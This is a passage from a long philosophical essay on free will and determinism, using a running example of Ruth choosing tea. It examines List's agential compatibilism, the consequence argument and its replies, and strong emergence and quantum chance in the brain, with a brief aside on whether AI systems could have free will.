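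The model doesn't represent this distinction. For the coin, the slit machine and Ruth alike, several microstates count as the same higher-level state and lead to different results. Galeazzi and Rendsvig say their criticism doesn't apply to List and Pivato's use of a similar model to explain how chance could emerge in a deterministic world. That is understandable, because a coin toss can be a matter of chance even if nobody can bring about a particular result. If Ruth's options are more than a matter of chance, the reason must come from how psychologists explain what she does, and so from the disputed claim that their explanations require real openness.

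List thinks that some machines could have free will. His 2025 *Synthese* paper applies the three conditions to AI systems and argues that deterministic algorithms are no obstacle, because free will depends on whether a system has options when we describe it as an agent. By his test of indispensability, a chess computer doesn't qualify, but a system too complex to explain without treating it as an agent might. He doesn't claim that any current system has free will, and he thinks a system could have it without being conscious or morally responsible. Martela's *Artificial intelligence and free will* (2025) also draws on List's conditions but goes further, arguing that agents built on large language models already have "functional free will". List avoids that phrase because it suggests that there is also a fuller, physical kind of free will, and he thinks the only kind is the one that belongs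 to agents.

### Explaining people and blaming them

Wright also objects that List has answered a different question from the traditional one, which is whether people have the kind of control that would justify holding them responsible. Economists and psychologists try to explain what people do, and their theories may well need to mention options. Wright compares this to the study of religion, where an anthropologist may have the best possible explanation of an ancient ritual without showing that anyone was right to perform it. Similarly, a theory could explain perfectly why people blame each other, and mention their belief that wrongdoers could have acted differently, even if that belief were false.

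List replied to Wright in personal correspondence that responsibility is itself an idea about agents, so we should judge claims about it at the level of agents, not particles. Wright agrees that it is an idea about agents, but answers that our ordinary idea of responsibility might still include a condition that determinism prevents anyone from meeting, and that nothing in List's argument rules this out.

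Wright is correct, but List claims less than the objection suggests. He told Carroll that free will in his sense is necessary for responsibility but not sufficient. Chimpanzees probably have it, and nobody thinks they are morally responsible. List also says that one can believe in free will and still want a justice system that aims more at rehabilitation than retribution. So even if he is right about open options, he has not shown that anyone deserves to suffer for choosing badly. Sceptics who deny basic desert can accept much of what he says.

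### Luck again

Libertarians who rely on chance in the brain have to explain why an undetermined choice isn't just luck. List faces the same question, because he requires that Ruth, in exactly the same psychological state, could have asked for coffee. According to Kokko, this makes her less able to act on her reasons. Suppose she has weighed everything up and correctly sees that tea is better. If she might still ask for coffee, she may end up with the drink she has good reason to avoid, even if she counts as the cause of the mistake.

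If "undecided" includes everything about Ruth's reasons, then m₃ differs from the other three microstates only in some detail unrelated to those reasons, and that detail makes her ask for coffee. But m₃ may instead differ in a way that matters to her, such as a fainter memory of the last time she lay awake. A fuller description of her mind would then separate m₃ from the other three. Once psychologists had included every such difference, the only openness left would come from details unrelated to her reasons.

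List replies that a person can endorse one option while others remain available, an idea he developed with Wlodek Rabinowicz. On his account, Ruth is responsible for asking for tea if she chooses it because she intentionally endorses it, she could have chosen something else, and her intention makes the difference to what she does. His example is Martin Luther, who refused to renounce his criticisms of the Catholic Church and supposedly said, "Here I stand; I can do no other." Dennett took this to show that a free choice doesn't require alternatives. List thinks Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values.

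Kokko asks whether Luther might have recanted, given all his values and his endorsement of standing firm. If he might have, then he was lucky to act as he did, which is not what he meant. If he couldn't have, then his psychology determined his choice, and List has said that determinism at that level would rule out free will. List and Rabinowicz avoid this problem only if they leave what Luther endorsed out of their description of his options.

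Kokko accepts that the choice was determined and changes List's theory to allow for it. In the revised theory, the options must be open before the person's reasons are taken into account, and those reasons should then determine the choice. Tea and coffee are both open to Ruth because nothing except her own deliberation rules either out. When she has finished deliberating, only tea remains. Kokko contrasts this with Alice, a kleptomaniac who steals whenever she is in a shop, whatever reasons she has not to. Alice's options are closed before she starts to deliberate.

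The same contrast explains why Luke isn't free to go outside. His fear keeps him at home however good his reasons for leaving, while Ruth would have asked for coffee if her friend had told her it was decaffeinated. On this version, indeterminism in Ruth's complete psychological state is neither necessary nor desirable. But Kokko has given up the libertarian half of List's view. List had promised to defend against Coyne Ruth's ability to ask for coffee while having the same reasons and weighing them the same way, and she lacks that ability if her reasons determine what she asks for.

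## Whether the past and the laws of physics take control away from us

Cyr and Gilley complained that List must let either the past or the laws of nature vary when he asks what Ruth can do. Their complaint draws on the best-known argument against compatibilism, the consequence argument. Peter van Inwagen published an early version in *The Incompatibility of Free Will and Determinism* (1975) and developed it in a book in 1983. Applied to Ruth, the argument is that if determinism is true, her request for tea is a consequence of the laws of nature and events in the remote past. Neither the laws nor what happened before she was born is up to her, so their consequences, including her request, aren't up to her either.

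Libertarians and some sceptics accept this argument. *No Easy Compatibilism* explains that source compatibilists can accept it too, because they think moral responsibility doesn't require the ability to do otherwise.

Chance in physics doesn't easily solve the problem. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) points out that the argument can be restated so that the state of the universe 100 million years ago fixes only the probabilities of our choices. A soul doesn't obviously help either. In *Physics and Free Will*, the philosopher of physics Jenann Ismael observes that even if our thoughts aren't physical, our bodies are, so the initial conditions of a deterministic universe would still determine how our bodies move.

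### The argument in symbols

Van Inwagen's formal version uses an operator, N, which Gustafsson (2017), in *A Strengthening of the Consequence Argument for Incompatibilism*, defines as follows:

N*p* = *p*, and no one has, or ever had, any choice about whether *p*

The box □ means that something is true in all possible circumstances, and *p* ⊃ *q* means that it isn't the case that *p* is true and *q* false. There are two rules:

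- **Alpha:** from □*p*, deduce N*p*.
- **Beta:** from N*p* and N(*p* ⊃ *q*), deduce N*q*.

Alpha is hard to dispute, since nobody has a choice about whether two and two make four. Beta also looks right. If nobody can do anything about a volcano erupting, or about the fact that the town will burn if it erupts, then it seems nobody has a choice about whether the town burns.

Let P₀ describe the complete state of the world at some time before there were any people, let L state all the laws of nature, and let T be the truth that Ruth asks for tea. The derivation, which also appears in *When the Will is Free*, has seven steps:

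1. □((P₀ & L) ⊃ T), because determinism is true.
2. □(P₀ ⊃ (L ⊃ T)), which is logically equivalent to step 1.
3. N(P₀ ⊃ (L ⊃ T)), from step 2 by Alpha.
4. NP₀, the premise that no one has a choice about the remote past.
5. N(L ⊃ T), from steps 3 and 4 by Beta.
6. NL, the premise that no one has a choice about the laws.
7. NT, from steps 5 and 6 by Beta.

Since T could be any truth at all, it follows that nobody has ever had a choice about anything.

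Beta may prove more than libertarians want. *When the Will is Free* discusses the claim that people who rely on Beta must accept that they have little or no freedom to do otherwise. Suppose Ruth has no choice, when she answers, about how much she wants to sleep. Suppose she also has no choice about whether someone who wants to sleep that much, and sees no reason to choose coffee, asks for tea. Beta then implies that she has no choice about asking for tea, even without the assumption of determinism.

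### A coin that nobody tosses

In 1996 Thomas McKay and David Johnson published a counterexample to Beta. In a simple version, Ruth has a fair coin in her pocket that she could toss but doesn't. The coin does not land heads, and she has no choice about this, because she can't make it land heads. If she tossed it, it might land tails.

The conditional "if the coin doesn't land heads, nobody tosses it" is also true. She could make it false only by tossing the coin and getting tails, and she can't make the coin land tails either, so she has no choice about it. Beta then implies that she has no choice about whether anyone tosses the coin. But she does, since she could easily take it out and toss it.

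The counterexample assumes that Ruth has a choice about something only if she can do something that *would* make it false. According to *Revisiting McKay and Johnson's counterexample to (β)* (2022), it also requires us to deny a principle called conditional excluded middle. Applied to the coin, this principle holds that either the coin would have landed heads if Ruth had tossed it, or it would not have landed heads if she had tossed it. Robert Stalnaker's theory of conditionals includes the principle, and Beta is valid on that theory. If the coin would in fact have landed heads, Ruth could have done something that would have made it land heads, although she could not have known this.

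Other philosophers have repaired the argument. David Widerker, and later Alicia Finch and Ted Warfield, used a rule that allows us to deduce N*q* from N*p* only if *p* makes *q* strictly necessary:

From N*p* and □(*p* ⊃ *q*), deduce N*q*.

The coin is no threat to this rule, because a coin that doesn't land heads could still be one that somebody tossed. The argument now needs only three steps:

1. N(P₀ & L), a premise.
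2. □((P₀ & L) ⊃ T), because determinism is true.
3. NT, from steps 1 and 2 by the new rule.

The repair creates a problem, because having no choice about each of two things doesn't entail having no choice about both together. For example, Ruth can't make the coin land heads and can't make it land tails, but she can make it land one way or the other. So someone could agree that Ruth has no choice about the past and no choice about the laws, and still deny that she has no choice about the two combined.

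Most compatibilists also ask what would have been different if she had asked for coffee. Gallow (2022) explains in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking* that standard theories of such conditionals have one of two awkward implications in a deterministic world. Either something would have violated the laws, or the initial conditions of the universe would have been different. Gallow outlines a theory that avoids both, but the best-known replies to van Inwagen each accept one of them.

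### Lewis on breaking the laws

David Lewis accepted the result about the laws in 1981, in *Are We Free to Break the Laws?* Suppose that Ruth had asked for coffee. On his account, the world would have been just as it actually was until shortly before she spoke. Then some tiny event, perhaps in her brain, would have broken one of the actual laws, and her request for coffee would have followed lawfully from that. Lewis distinguishes two claims about her:

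- Ruth could have done something such that, if she had done it, some event would have broken a law.
- Ruth could have broken a law.

He accepts only that Ruth could have done something which, if she had done it, would have meant that some event had broken a law. Someone who could throw a stone faster than light would be able to break a law, because the stone's flight would itself be the violation. Asking for coffee would neither be a violation nor cause one, since the violation would have happened before she asked.

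Lewis therefore thinks that van Inwagen's premise about the laws is ambiguous. If it means that nobody can break a law, it is true, but it doesn't follow that Ruth had to ask for tea. If it means that nobody can do anything that would require a law to have been broken earlier, the conclusion follows, but compatibilists have no reason to accept the premise.

Van Inwagen replied that Lewis is still committed to an ability to perform miracles. Beebee (2018), in *Lewis's response to the Consequence Argument revisited*, defends Lewis against this charge, but she thinks that, given his view of what laws are, he can't rule out that people have this ability. To fix this, she proposes understanding abilities in a broadly conditional way.

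Something like this seems necessary. Consider a prisoner in a locked cell. If he had walked out, the door would already have been unlocked, and his walking out wouldn't have unlocked it. It doesn't follow that he could have walked out. Lewis needs to explain why Ruth is different, and the natural explanation is that she would have asked for coffee if she had chosen to, whereas the prisoner would have failed to leave however hard he tried. But this brings back the difficulty about Luke, who would go outside if he chose to and yet isn't free to go. Beebee acknowledges that incompatibilists tend to reject conditional accounts of ability.

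### One second and 300,000 kilometres

In *Rethinking Time and Determinism*, Ismael (2023) replies by examining how much of the world it takes to determine an action, starting with Newtonian physics. A list of every event in history up to the moment when Ruth's friend asks the question, combined with Newton's laws, doesn't entail that Ruth asks for tea. The equations also have solutions in which everything on the list happens but the pull of some further body changes what happens next. To get the entailment, we have to add that the list leaves nothing out.

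Under relativity, no influence travels faster than light, which limits the events that can affect a given outcome. Fixing what happens in the kitchen one second from now requires the complete state of a region one light-second in radius. That is about 300,000 kilometres, more than three-quarters of the way to the Moon. Torek notes in *How Manipulation Arguments Mischaracterize Determinism* that for an action thirty years from now, the radius is thirty light-years.

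Deery and Nahmias conclude that even in a deterministic world, no one can predict with certainty an event that depends on things whose light hasn't yet reached the person predicting it. Ismael further concludes that although the total state of the universe at one time determines its state at any other time, nobody occupies a position from which a settled past determines the future.

Van Inwagen can reply that his P₀ was always the complete state of the world, so he never needed local events to determine anything. Of the events a billion years ago that bear on Ruth's next second, the most distant aren't in her past as relativity defines it, because their light hasn't quite reached her. This doesn't help Ismael, because van Inwagen's argument requires only that Ruth has no choice about those events, and she can no more influence them than she can influence the extinction of the dinosaurs.

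It is also unlikely that anything will arrive from space during that second and change Ruth's order, so in practice the state of her brain and the kitchen may be enough to determine it. Ismael has refuted the idea that local events strictly necessitate what Ruth says, but not the consequence argument. Ismael says she doesn't intend the chapter to solve the problem of free will.

*Architects of Our Own Experience* (Evans, 2024) summarises another reply from Ismael's book *How Physics Makes Us Free* (2016). Ismael thinks we get the idea of compulsion from pushing and pulling things, and then wrongly read it into physics. In her view, determinism is a logical relation between states of the world, not a force that one state exerts on the next. The laws are patterns of regularity, not "iron rails", and people's actions contribute to those patterns.

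Torek builds on this with an example in which Alice leaves for work at eight and, two weeks later, a particular snowflake blows off an Antarctic ice shelf. If she had left a second earlier, the slightly different breezes by her front door would eventually have led to a different snowflake blowing away. If the laws of physics work in both directions, we can trace her departure forwards to Antarctic snow that she doesn't control, just as we can trace it back to the remote past. Nobody would infer from the snow that she doesn't control when she leaves. Torek thinks the inference from the past is no better, because the microscopic past would also have been different if she had left at another time.

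Torek uses the same point against arguments like Pereboom's. In a story by Alfred Mele, a goddess called Diana designs an embryo so that the man it becomes, Ernie, will perform a certain act thirty years later. In Torek's version, the act is stealing a wallet. Diana stands outside physics, and she would have made sure the theft happened even if Ernie had deliberated differently. If the microscopic past, unlike Diana, isn't independent of people in this way, then manipulation does differ from ordinary determinism in a relevant way after all.

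The obvious objection is that Alice's leaving helps to cause the snowflake to blow away, whereas the past causes her to leave. Torek answers that one-way causation does not appear in a complete microscopic description. But anyone who says this still has to explain why we make a difference to tomorrow and not to yesterday.

### Laws that govern and laws that summarise

Ismael's claim that laws don't compel anyone depends on what laws are. *Strong Determinism* (Chen, 2022) describes two main views. On the summarising, or Humean, view, the basic facts are what there is at each place and time, and the laws are the axioms of the system that best summarises those facts, balancing simplicity against informativeness. On the governing view, laws are facts in addition to what happens, and they constrain what can happen.

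Esfeld (2018), in *Why determinism in physics has no implications for free will*, argues that the summarising view removes the conflict. On this view the motions come first, including those of Ruth's throat, and the laws come afterwards. The laws and an earlier state of the world still entail that she asks for tea, but somewhat as an accurate history book entails what Napoleon did without making him do it. Esfeld also points out that deterministic laws and the present state entail the past, although nobody thinks the laws bring the past about. He thinks a conflict can arise only if laws necessitate events, because something independent of Ruth's decision would then make it necessary.

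Esfeld suggests that if Ruth had ordered differently, the equations of physics would have been the same, but the initial values of certain quantities, such as the wave function of the universe, would have been slightly different. He treats these quantities only as devices for summarising how particles move, so their correct values depend on everything that ever happens. The initial wave function is therefore fixed only at the end of the universe, "so to speak", he says. This means that a complete description of the world before Ruth was born contains some information about what she later does, so it is no longer obvious that she has no choice about that description.

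This is the best answer to the objection that the complete state of the world still fixes Ruth's act. If laws summarise what happens, "fixes" means only "entails", and what entails the act depends partly on the act itself. If laws govern what happens, they hold whatever Ruth does, and if the past is equally independent of her, van Inwagen's premises look as strong as they did at the start.

Esfeld concedes that the summarising view can't explain why particles move in regular patterns, and he thinks science can't explain it either. Anyone who finds it incredible that countless particles follow the same simple equations with nothing making them do so has a reason to prefer governing laws. But someone who accepts governing laws can't rely on Esfeld's reply.

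### Loewer and the low-entropy past

Barry Loewer's reply promises to explain why we influence tomorrow and not yesterday. Loewer (2020), in *The Consequence Argument Meets the Mentaculus*, thinks that Lewis was on the right track but relied on a defective account of conditionals. His replacement comes from statistical mechanics. With the philosopher David Albert, he defends a theory that they call the Mentaculus, which has three ingredients:

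- the fundamental laws of motion
- the Past Hypothesis, a law that the universe began in a state of very low entropy
- a probability distribution over the microstates compatible with that beginning

Like Carroll, Loewer traces the difference between past and future largely to the universe's low-entropy beginning. He hopes to explain the "arrows" of time this way, including the asymmetry of influence. A small difference in Ruth's brain can lead to a large difference later, such as which jar her friend opens, but it doesn't imply a comparable difference earlier, because the low-entropy beginning and the many records of the past leave the large-scale past much as it was.

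As Chen presents Loewer's view, the premise about the past is that no two decisions open to Ruth are such that the world would have been in one earlier state if she had made the first and in an incompatible earlier state if she had made the second. Loewer rejects this premise but keeps the one about the laws. In his view, if Ruth had asked for coffee, the laws would have been the same and she would still have drunk two cups that day, but the particles of the remote past would have been arranged slightly differently. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* calls this kind of reply "multiple-pasts compatibilism".

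Loewer says openly what Cyr and Gilley thought List had left unsaid, and he can accept that the complete earlier state fixes what Ruth does. He adds that if she had done something else, the earlier state would have been different. This answers van Inwagen if having a choice about something depends only on what would have been the case had one acted differently. But the prisoner is a problem here too, since the past would also have been different if he had walked out. And an incompatibilist can insist that people are free only to add to the actual past. Loewer can reject that requirement, but physics doesn't require him to. This is the old disagreement over whether "could have done otherwise" means could have done otherwise given exactly the same past.

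His theory may also give people more influence over the past than he wants. Chen mentions arguments by Adam Elga and others that, under the Mentaculus, people sometimes have causal influence over past events, even over whether Atlantis existed.

Chen's own objection concerns strong determinism, the thesis that the fundamental laws permit exactly one history of the universe. Ordinary determinism allows many possible histories. If the laws permit only one, a different past would require different laws, so Loewer could no longer say that Ruth influences the microscopic past but not the laws.

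Strong determinism is less far-fetched than it sounds. Chen's example, the Everettian Wentaculus, combines many-worlds quantum mechanics with a simple law that specifies a unique initial state. If this theory makes the same predictions as its rivals, no experiment could reveal whether our world is strongly deterministic. The objection applies on both views of laws, but it is stronger on the governing view, because people who hold that view would have to say that Ruth's choice of drink makes a difference to what governs the universe. People who think that laws summarise events already believe that the laws depend on what happens.

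### Rovelli on ignoring physical links

In *Agency in Physics*, the physicist Carlo Rovelli (2020) reaches a similar view from a different starting point. He thinks that when we call something an agent, we leave part of its physics out of the description. A gas warms up when something compresses it, whether a person pushes a piston or the wind drives air down a mountainside. If we are interested only in the gas, we can treat the person or the wind as an agent, because we don't ask what made them act. Similarly, a meteorite is an "external agent" in an account of the Moon's surface. A person is an "independent agent", whose internal workings are too complex for us to reconstruct.

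As in List's model, the large-scale state of the world can then have several possible futures. Rovelli wants to know why the branches open towards the future. His answer is that choosing one of N alternatives produces log₂N bits of information, and that an increase in entropy has to pay for it. He illustrates this with a warm body that occasionally touches a colder one made up of N parts. At each contact, heat usually passes to one of the parts, which stays warmer than the others for a while. If there are eight parts, which one warms up carries three bits of information. In suitable units, the requirement is

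log₂N < ΔS

where ΔS is the increase in entropy. If the two bodies had the same temperature, the process couldn't select anything.

The model explains how a large-scale process can have one past and several futures. It doesn't explain deciding, since the warm body has no control over which part it heats. Rovelli doesn't dispute that the complete state fixes what happens. He holds that microphysics remains closed and that agency is "*always* nothing else than ignoring some physical links".

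Rovelli also distinguishes two cases. If Ruth's values and reasons fully explain her choice, then her large-scale state determines it, as a chess computer's program determines its move. If they don't, microscopic details make the difference. The branching he describes therefore occurs only when her values and reasons don't settle the choice, which is where Kokko thought List's account left her choice to luck. So Rovelli's reply depends less than the others on what laws are. He can explain why the future seems open to us and the past doesn't, but a sceptic about free will could accept that explanation and remain a sceptic.

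### Starting from the agent

Jessica Taylor, who writes about decision theory and artificial intelligence, has proposed starting with an agent who can observe and act, and asking what physical laws mean to that agent, rather than looking for agents in a world that physics has already described. For example, an agent can test the hypothesis that a match will light when struck by striking it. On this approach, physics consists of hypotheses that agents could refute by acting and observing the results.

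A law about one's own action is unusual because the agent can refute it at will. If Ruth read in a physics book that she would ask for tea, she could ask for coffee. Taylor considers an agent who runs on a computer and tries to work out its own next action in order to do the opposite. It would have to simulate the computer up to the moment of the action, and by the time it had finished, that moment would have passed. So the agent never gets the chance to contradict the prediction. Taylor concludes that if free will and determinism are compatible, it is because of limits on what the agent can know.

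A reader objected that determinists never claimed anyone could know in advance the function that fixes a person's actions. This is fair, because van Inwagen's argument doesn't depend on prediction. Taylor could answer that van Inwagen's argument relies on a view of the whole world from outside, which the proposal rejects. But the proposal has to assume someone who can strike the match, so it can't explain how particles could make up such a person.

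## Strong emergence, chance in the brain and the completeness of physics

Carroll, List and Loewer all accept that the complete physical state of Ruth and her surroundings fixes what she says, or at least how likely she is to say it. Some philosophers and scientists think this concedes too much. A few of them believe that people have powers physics leaves out. Others believe that physics allows several outcomes and that the person determines which one happens.

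### Wilson's argument from experience

In *Précis of Metaphysical Emergence*, a summary of her 2021 book, Jessica Wilson (2024) says she thinks that what compatibilists call free will is weakly emergent and "abundant". Ruth's deliberation depends on the late hour and the two cups she has already had, but countless details of her atoms could have been different without affecting her choice. Wilson regards this insensitivity to detail as typical of weak emergence, which she defines by comparing the causal powers of the two levels.

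She thinks people also have a stronger freedom, which no law of nature governs, whether deterministic or probabilistic. Her argument is:

1. We experience ourselves as seeming to choose freely, in ways that go beyond anything the laws of nature govern.
2. Unless there are good reasons not to take this experience at face value, we are entitled to take it at face value.
3. There are no such reasons.
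4. So we are entitled to take it at face value.

Wilson considers the claim about experience clearly true and says that even people who reject libertarianism agree with it. But the argument requires that when Ruth asks for tea, she is aware that no law fixes her choice. This doesn't follow from her not being aware of any such law. If Yudkowsky is right about how people use "could", a deterministic decision-maker would also feel that its options were open.

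In her defence, Wilson mostly argues that there are no good reasons for doubt. She focuses on Libet's experiments, which she thinks are compatible with this stronger freedom. The success of physics is a more obvious reason for doubt. If every particle in Ruth's brain obeys the known laws, her experience of choosing in a way that goes beyond them is mistaken, whatever Libet found.

Wilson is generally slow to accept strong emergence. She rejects the argument from philosophical zombies and doesn't think complicated behaviour is a sign of new powers. John Stuart Mill and C. D. Broad thought it was, because they saw wholes whose behaviour was not the sum of what their parts did. Wilson says this was reasonable at the time, but people have since built systems, such as the Game of Life, that behave this way with nothing fundamentally new in them. She thinks free choice is the one case where there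 is already good reason to believe in strong emergence.

### A force that appears only in complex things

Wilson is clear about what this would mean for physics. There would have to be at least one fundamental force or interaction that physicists don't yet recognise. The general laws of motion could stay as they are, because the new force would simply be one more thing to put into them. For an ion of mass *m* in one of Ruth's nerve cells, the Newtonian version would be

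*ma* = F_known + F_new

where F_new is zero for an ion in a glass of water and stops being zero only when matter is organised in the right way.

Wilson thinks physicists have already accepted a fundamental interaction that depends on how parts are arranged. Energy seemed to go missing when atomic nuclei, which are complex, underwent beta decay, and the attempt to explain this led to the weak nuclear interaction. The precedent is weaker than she suggests, because physicists now attribute beta decay to individual quarks, and muons, which have no known parts, decay through the same interaction.

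Strong emergence also faces the collapse objection, the worry that the idea makes no sense. If particles in a certain arrangement always produce a power to choose, then the particles have the power to produce whatever that choice produces, so nothing new has appeared. One of Wilson's answers is to sort powers by the interaction responsible for them. A magnet attracts a pin because of electromagnetism, not gravity. Similarly, Ruth's particles would have the power to choose because of a new interaction, not the known ones. This makes strong emergence coherent, but whether it occurs then depends on whether the new interaction exists.

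Timothy O'Connor attributes the new power to the person as a whole. In work with Hong Yu Wong, he treats emergence as a causal process in which a physical system organised in the right way produces a fundamentally new feature that can then affect the system. On his view, Ruth's reasons make it more likely that she will choose tea, but she produces the choice herself. His account includes the person Nagel couldn't find among the events, but like Wilson's, it implies that physics is incomplete.

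### What physicists have tested

Carroll's objection to all such views is that in quantum field theory an electron responds only to the fields at its own position, a point he also used to support his causal box argument. If Ruth's decision made an electron move in a way those fields did not cause, quantum field theory would be false inside her head. In his 2016 Preposterous Universe post, Carroll limits the claim to the conditions of everyday life, which include those in a brain, and says there is basically no evidence of any such influence.

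The theory's prediction of how strongly an electron behaves like a magnet agrees with measurements to about one part in a trillion. Carroll has argued elsewhere that no unknown field could be moving electrons in the brain. Any field that affected electrons strongly enough to matter there should also show up in particle collisions, which physicists have studied at far higher energies than any in the body.

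Physiologists have looked for special forces in living things too. In the 1890s Max Rubner kept dogs in a sealed chamber and found that the energy they gave off matched the energy in their food to within about one per cent. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley calculated the shape and speed of a nerve impulse in a squid from the flow of sodium and potassium ions across the cell membrane, without needing any force unknown to chemists.

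None of this directly tests the physics of a decision. Nobody has followed an electron through a working brain and compared its path with the one the equations predict, and nobody could calculate that path. A force that exists only in highly organised matter would not appear when two electrons collide, and if it conserved energy, Rubner's measurements would not have detected it either.

Wilson's hypothesis is therefore consistent with the direct tests, but only because it places the new force where measurement is hardest. The same laws have held for atoms, molecules, crystals and nerve membranes, so anyone who believes in the force has to explain why it appears only in more complex systems. The case for the completeness of physics in the brain is a well-supported extrapolation from these results. Wilson's argument for the force rests on an experience that people can describe without mentioning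 laws at all.

### Emergence without a new force

In *Emergent Will*, the physicist Jan Scheffel (2024) tries to show from complexity alone that the mind is independent of its neurons. He says that a conscious agent has free will if its behaviour follows its intentions, if subconscious processes don't generate those intentions, and if its mind is "ontologically open", meaning that its future can't be reduced to the states of its neurons even when nothing outside interferes. He doesn't require the ability to do otherwise, and he would expect two identical, isolated conscious systems to behave in the same way.

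Scheffel bases his case for openness on limits to information. The physicist Seth Lloyd estimated in 2002 that the whole universe could have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ elementary operations. Scheffel argues that a full account of consciousness in terms of neurons would need more information than nature can represent. He concludes that neurons do not determine the behaviour of consciousness, which in a sense "comes as a surprise to nature".

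A simple example shows the problem with this step. A ring of 400 on-off switches has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible states, which is also about 10¹²⁰, so nobody could ever list what each state leads to. Suppose that every second each switch copies the one to its left. Every state then has exactly one successor, whether or not anyone can list all the successors. Scheffel would have to show that neurons differ from the switches in this respect, and his expectation about the two identical systems suggests that they don't.

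Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, also want a higher level that affects the lower one without breaking any physical law. They first show why coarse-graining can't provide this. Let *x* be the detailed state of a system and let X = b(*x*) be a higher-level state that supervenes on it. Even if the law for *x* mentions X, we can rewrite it without X:

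*x*ₜ₊₁ = p(*x*ₜ, Xₜ) = p(*x*ₜ, b(*x*ₜ)) = p′(*x*ₜ)

They therefore add something that doesn't supervene on *x*. This is a sequence of symbols, *c*, that specifies an equation for the lower level to satisfy and changes according to a law of its own. Leaving out inputs from the surroundings, the model is

*x*ₜ₊₁ = p(*x*ₜ, error(*x*ₜ, *c*ₜ))
*c*ₜ₊₁ = P(*c*ₜ)

The error measures how far the lower level is from satisfying the equation, and feedback reduces this error. Suppose one operation multiplies a number by 3, another adds 2, and *c* requires that their order not matter. Adding first turns *d* into 3*d* + 6 and multiplying first turns it into 3*d* + 2, so the error is 4. The feedback might remove the error by gradually changing the added number from 2 to 0. If *c* then specifies a different equation, the lower level starts to move towards a different goal. Ohmura and colleagues equate the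 "I" that starts an action with the law that changes *c*.

The model shows how one part of a system can set goals for another, as a programmable thermostat does. But *c* is independent of *x* only because *x* leaves it out. In a brain, something physical has to store *c*. If we include that physical part in the detailed state, the whole state follows a single law again and the original derivation applies. Ohmura and colleagues say their model preserves causal closure, so Carroll has no reason to object to it. For the same reason, the model gives Ruth no freedom from physics, and P constrains her as much as any other law. Ohmura and colleagues also admit it is unclear how an experimenter could intervene on such states in a real brain.

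### Whether quantum chance reaches the neurons

Other defenders of free will don't want to add anything to physics, because they think it already leaves the future open. In *Reframing the Free Will Debate*, Potter, Ellis and Mitchell (2025) criticise "Las Vegas arguments", the arguments that whatever happens in the quantum realm stays there. Henry Potter works on the philosophy of biology, Kevin Mitchell is a neuroscientist, and George Ellis is the physicist who argued that scepticism about free will is self-defeating.

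Some philosophers appeal to decoherence, the process in which a quantum system loses its interference effects by interacting with its surroundings. Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that decoherence in the brain would take at most about 10⁻¹³ seconds, while a nerve impulse lasts about a thousandth of a second. This is a problem for anyone who thinks that the brain is a quantum computer. But Potter, Ellis and Mitchell point out that decoherence doesn't select which of the possible outcomes occurs, so if that selection is random, decoherence doesn't remove the randomness.

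Another reason for ignoring quantum chance is that large numbers of random events tend to average out, as they do in the temperature of a gas. This works for planetary orbits over ordinary periods, and engineers design robots so that it works for them too. It is less reliable in chaotic systems, where a small difference δ₀ grows roughly as

δ(*t*) ≈ δ₀e^(λ*t*)

with λ setting the speed. If a difference grows tenfold every second, a discrepancy of one part in a billion becomes as large as the whole system in nine seconds. A large molecule in the water of a cell undergoes about 10¹⁴ collisions per second, and the uncertainty principle means that its position and momentum are never both exact. Potter, Ellis and Mitchell conclude that since brain activity is chaotic, its large-scale course is open as well. How soon chance makes a difference depends on λ, though, and choosing a drink takes only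 a few seconds.

Potter, Ellis and Mitchell concede there is little evidence that single quantum events can generally affect whether a neuron fires. They also know of no evidence that decisions in mammals are generally sensitive to one neuron firing once, and they say nervous systems are often built to be insensitive to such details.

Vision is a partial exception. In 2016 Jonathan Tinsley and colleagues asked people in the dark to say which of two moments had contained a single photon. They were right 51.6% of the time, barely better than guessing, but 60% of the time when they felt most confident. Whether a cell in the eye absorbs a photon is a quantum event, so quantum chance can apparently affect what a person says. But the eye evolved to amplify faint light, so the experiment tells us little about whether quantum chance affects decisions such as choosing between tea and coffee.

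Potter, Ellis and Mitchell think that everything in the brain is slightly indefinite all the time, and they therefore don't look for a special quantum event behind each choice. They also think the future becomes less definite the further ahead one looks. In his book *Free Agents* (2023), Mitchell says that anyone who glimpsed the future would see "a world out of focus" rather than a set of separate paths.

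They go too far when they conclude that determinism is false. They say Bell's theorem, a result about the correlations between distant particles, seems to rule out hidden variables that would make quantum events deterministic. The theorem rules out only local hidden variables, as they note in a later version of the paper, so it doesn't exclude Bohm's theory, which is nonlocal. They dismiss the many-worlds interpretation because they think it doesn't explain why we see only one outcome, but its supporters think it does.

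They also use Flavio Del Santo and Nicolas Gisin's argument that no physical quantity can have an exact value, because an exact value has infinitely many digits and a finite region of space can hold only a finite amount of information. The argument assumes that having an exact value means storing every digit, which the limit on information doesn't establish. Their narrower point is convincing. If quantum events are random, nobody has shown that the randomness stops before it reaches the brain.

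### Whether the organism can settle what physics leaves open

An open future doesn't by itself give an organism control over what happens. Potter and Mitchell begin their explanation of control with what Ellis calls "causal slack", in a chapter of *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency* (Potter, 2025). If the laws for particles leave many outcomes possible, the way a system is organised can narrow them down. The software running on a computer constrains where electrons flow, although every electron still obeys the laws of physics. Organisms also constrain what happens inside them, and evolution has favoured those that do it in ways that keep them alive. Potter and Mitchell want to explain how an organism manages to do what it wants when almost anything might happen to it and most of those outcomes would be fatal.

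This describes control well, but Carroll could accept the computer example without changing his mind. A program in a running computer is an arrangement of electric charges, and each electron responds to the fields that those charges produce at its position. Likewise, if quantum theory is complete, the full physical state of Ruth's brain, including the connections between her neurons, already fixes the chance that she will ask for tea.

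Suppose this chance is 90%. If Ruth as a whole can raise it further, people in her state will choose tea more often than quantum theory predicts, and Potter and Mitchell need the kind of new influence that Wilson accepts. If she can't, her organisation has already had its effect as part of her physical state, which would be weak emergence with some chance added. It is hard to see how Potter and Mitchell can both deny that the low-level laws are "causally comprehensive" and say that organisation adds constraints without changing those laws.

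### The problem of luck

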